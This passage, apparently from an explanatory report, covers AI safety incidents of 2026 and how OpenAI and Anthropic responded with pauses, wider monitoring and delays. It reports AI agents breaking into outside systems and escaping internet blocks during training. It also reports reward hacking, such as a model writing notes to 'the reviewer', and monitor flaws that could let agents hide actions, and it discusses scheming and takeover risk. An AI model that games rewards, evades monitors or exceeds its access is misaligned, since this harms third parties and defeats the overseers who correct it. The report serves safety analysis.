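A second reply is that a misaligned system need not plan to seize power. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that a system which cheats for high scores, or applies its training wrongly in a new situation, could fail without threatening humanity's existence. On this view, the danger depends largely on how often misaligned systems scheme. If there were a 40 per cent chance that developers failed to align a very capable system, and a quarter of such failures produced a schemer, the chance of getting one would be 10 per cent. If three quarters did, it would be 30 per cent.

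Anthropic's findings about its own incidents are reassuring. Each incident involved a single copy of a model trying to solve the exercise it had been given, and the company found no sign of wider goals or attempts to hide evidence. Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' recklessness and their habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Mythos 5 did stop when researchers replayed the incident with unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

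Recklessness is still dangerous in a capable system. An unreleased Anthropic model also broke into outside systems, then stopped after identifying them as real. When the researchers re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original run alone made it look much safer than it was. A stronger system with the same habits might do something irreversible while carrying out an ordinary task, although it would have less reason than a scheming system to hide the fault beforehand.

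The third reply is that a failed takeover attempt would be an unusually persuasive lesson. Another commenter on the post asked whether the AI would also get only one try, in which case the first attempt might well fail and warn people. Someone else answered that a failed attempt would probably not bring lasting protection against later ones. People might contain the system, announce new precautions and go on building.

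No system tried to disempower humanity in 2026, so that year's events can't settle the disagreement. But several alarming failures occurred, and the developers' responses are some evidence of how they would react to a worse one.

### What OpenAI paused and resumed

OpenAI reacted to the Hugging Face attack within days of learning that its own agents were responsible. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

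OpenAI closed the gap that had left the agents unobserved. It had previously focused its monitoring on the internal use and training runs it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

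On 20 September another research model got past a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models.

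In the terms of the race model, discovery had become much faster. It took fifteen minutes, compared with July, when OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents. The comparison is rough because the two events were different. Stopping the run took longer than finding the problem. OpenAI's August rules told staff who received the most serious kind of alert to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert was of that kind, staff took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

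During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. Reuters reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, that OpenAI fixed them, and that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The pause lasted at most 11 days. METR and Redwood Research, which had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, said they had not verified the company's claim to have patched those affecting its live safeguards. One of the weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

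OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model involved on 20 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6.

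### What Anthropic paused and delayed

Anthropic had warnings well before its incidents became public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its staff saw signs of reward hacking in February while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The staff discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier point.

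In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for about a month. It withdrew more than 10 per cent of those in use until staff fixed them. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse behaviour, and that the faults it missed contributed to the later incidents. In some cases a monitor had flagged a faulty environment, but a human reviewer had dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

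After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own hacking evaluations. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this work had resumed, with new software that blocked attempts to escape from a test and alerted a person. Some environments remained out of use. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause in training over such incidents.

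OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts, where it discovered a failure of its own. This is the strongest evidence in the episode that people can learn from a warning that did not come from academics. But it depended on OpenAI making its failure public, and companies do not always volunteer such information. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

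The first alarm also helped uncover earlier problems. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and, by late October, had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The company probably would not have looked so hard if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack.

Both companies had more success fixing the safeguards around their models than fixing the models themselves. They could isolate computers and extend monitoring within weeks. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's self-serving reasoning and found no single cause. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain some of the improvement, but it is cautious about how models would behave outside a simulation.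 A second chance that cuts the rate of harmful acts by more than half is valuable, but it would not be enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe on its first real opportunity.

Stronger containment may also be inadequate for such a system. OpenAI had begun strengthening its research environments by August, but a model still reached the internet in September. It did no reported harm, and the monitors caught it quickly. If a system had also been able to defeat the monitors, OpenAI would have had no alert to respond to.

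On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pre-training its next model until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before building a more capable system.

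UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Anthropic had also dealt with over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Before a critical try, developers would have to slow down in this way without waiting for a failure to persuade them.

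But Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide when it has met it. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Smaller experiments have continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Amodei called a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued that only a law could make every company comply with safety rules.
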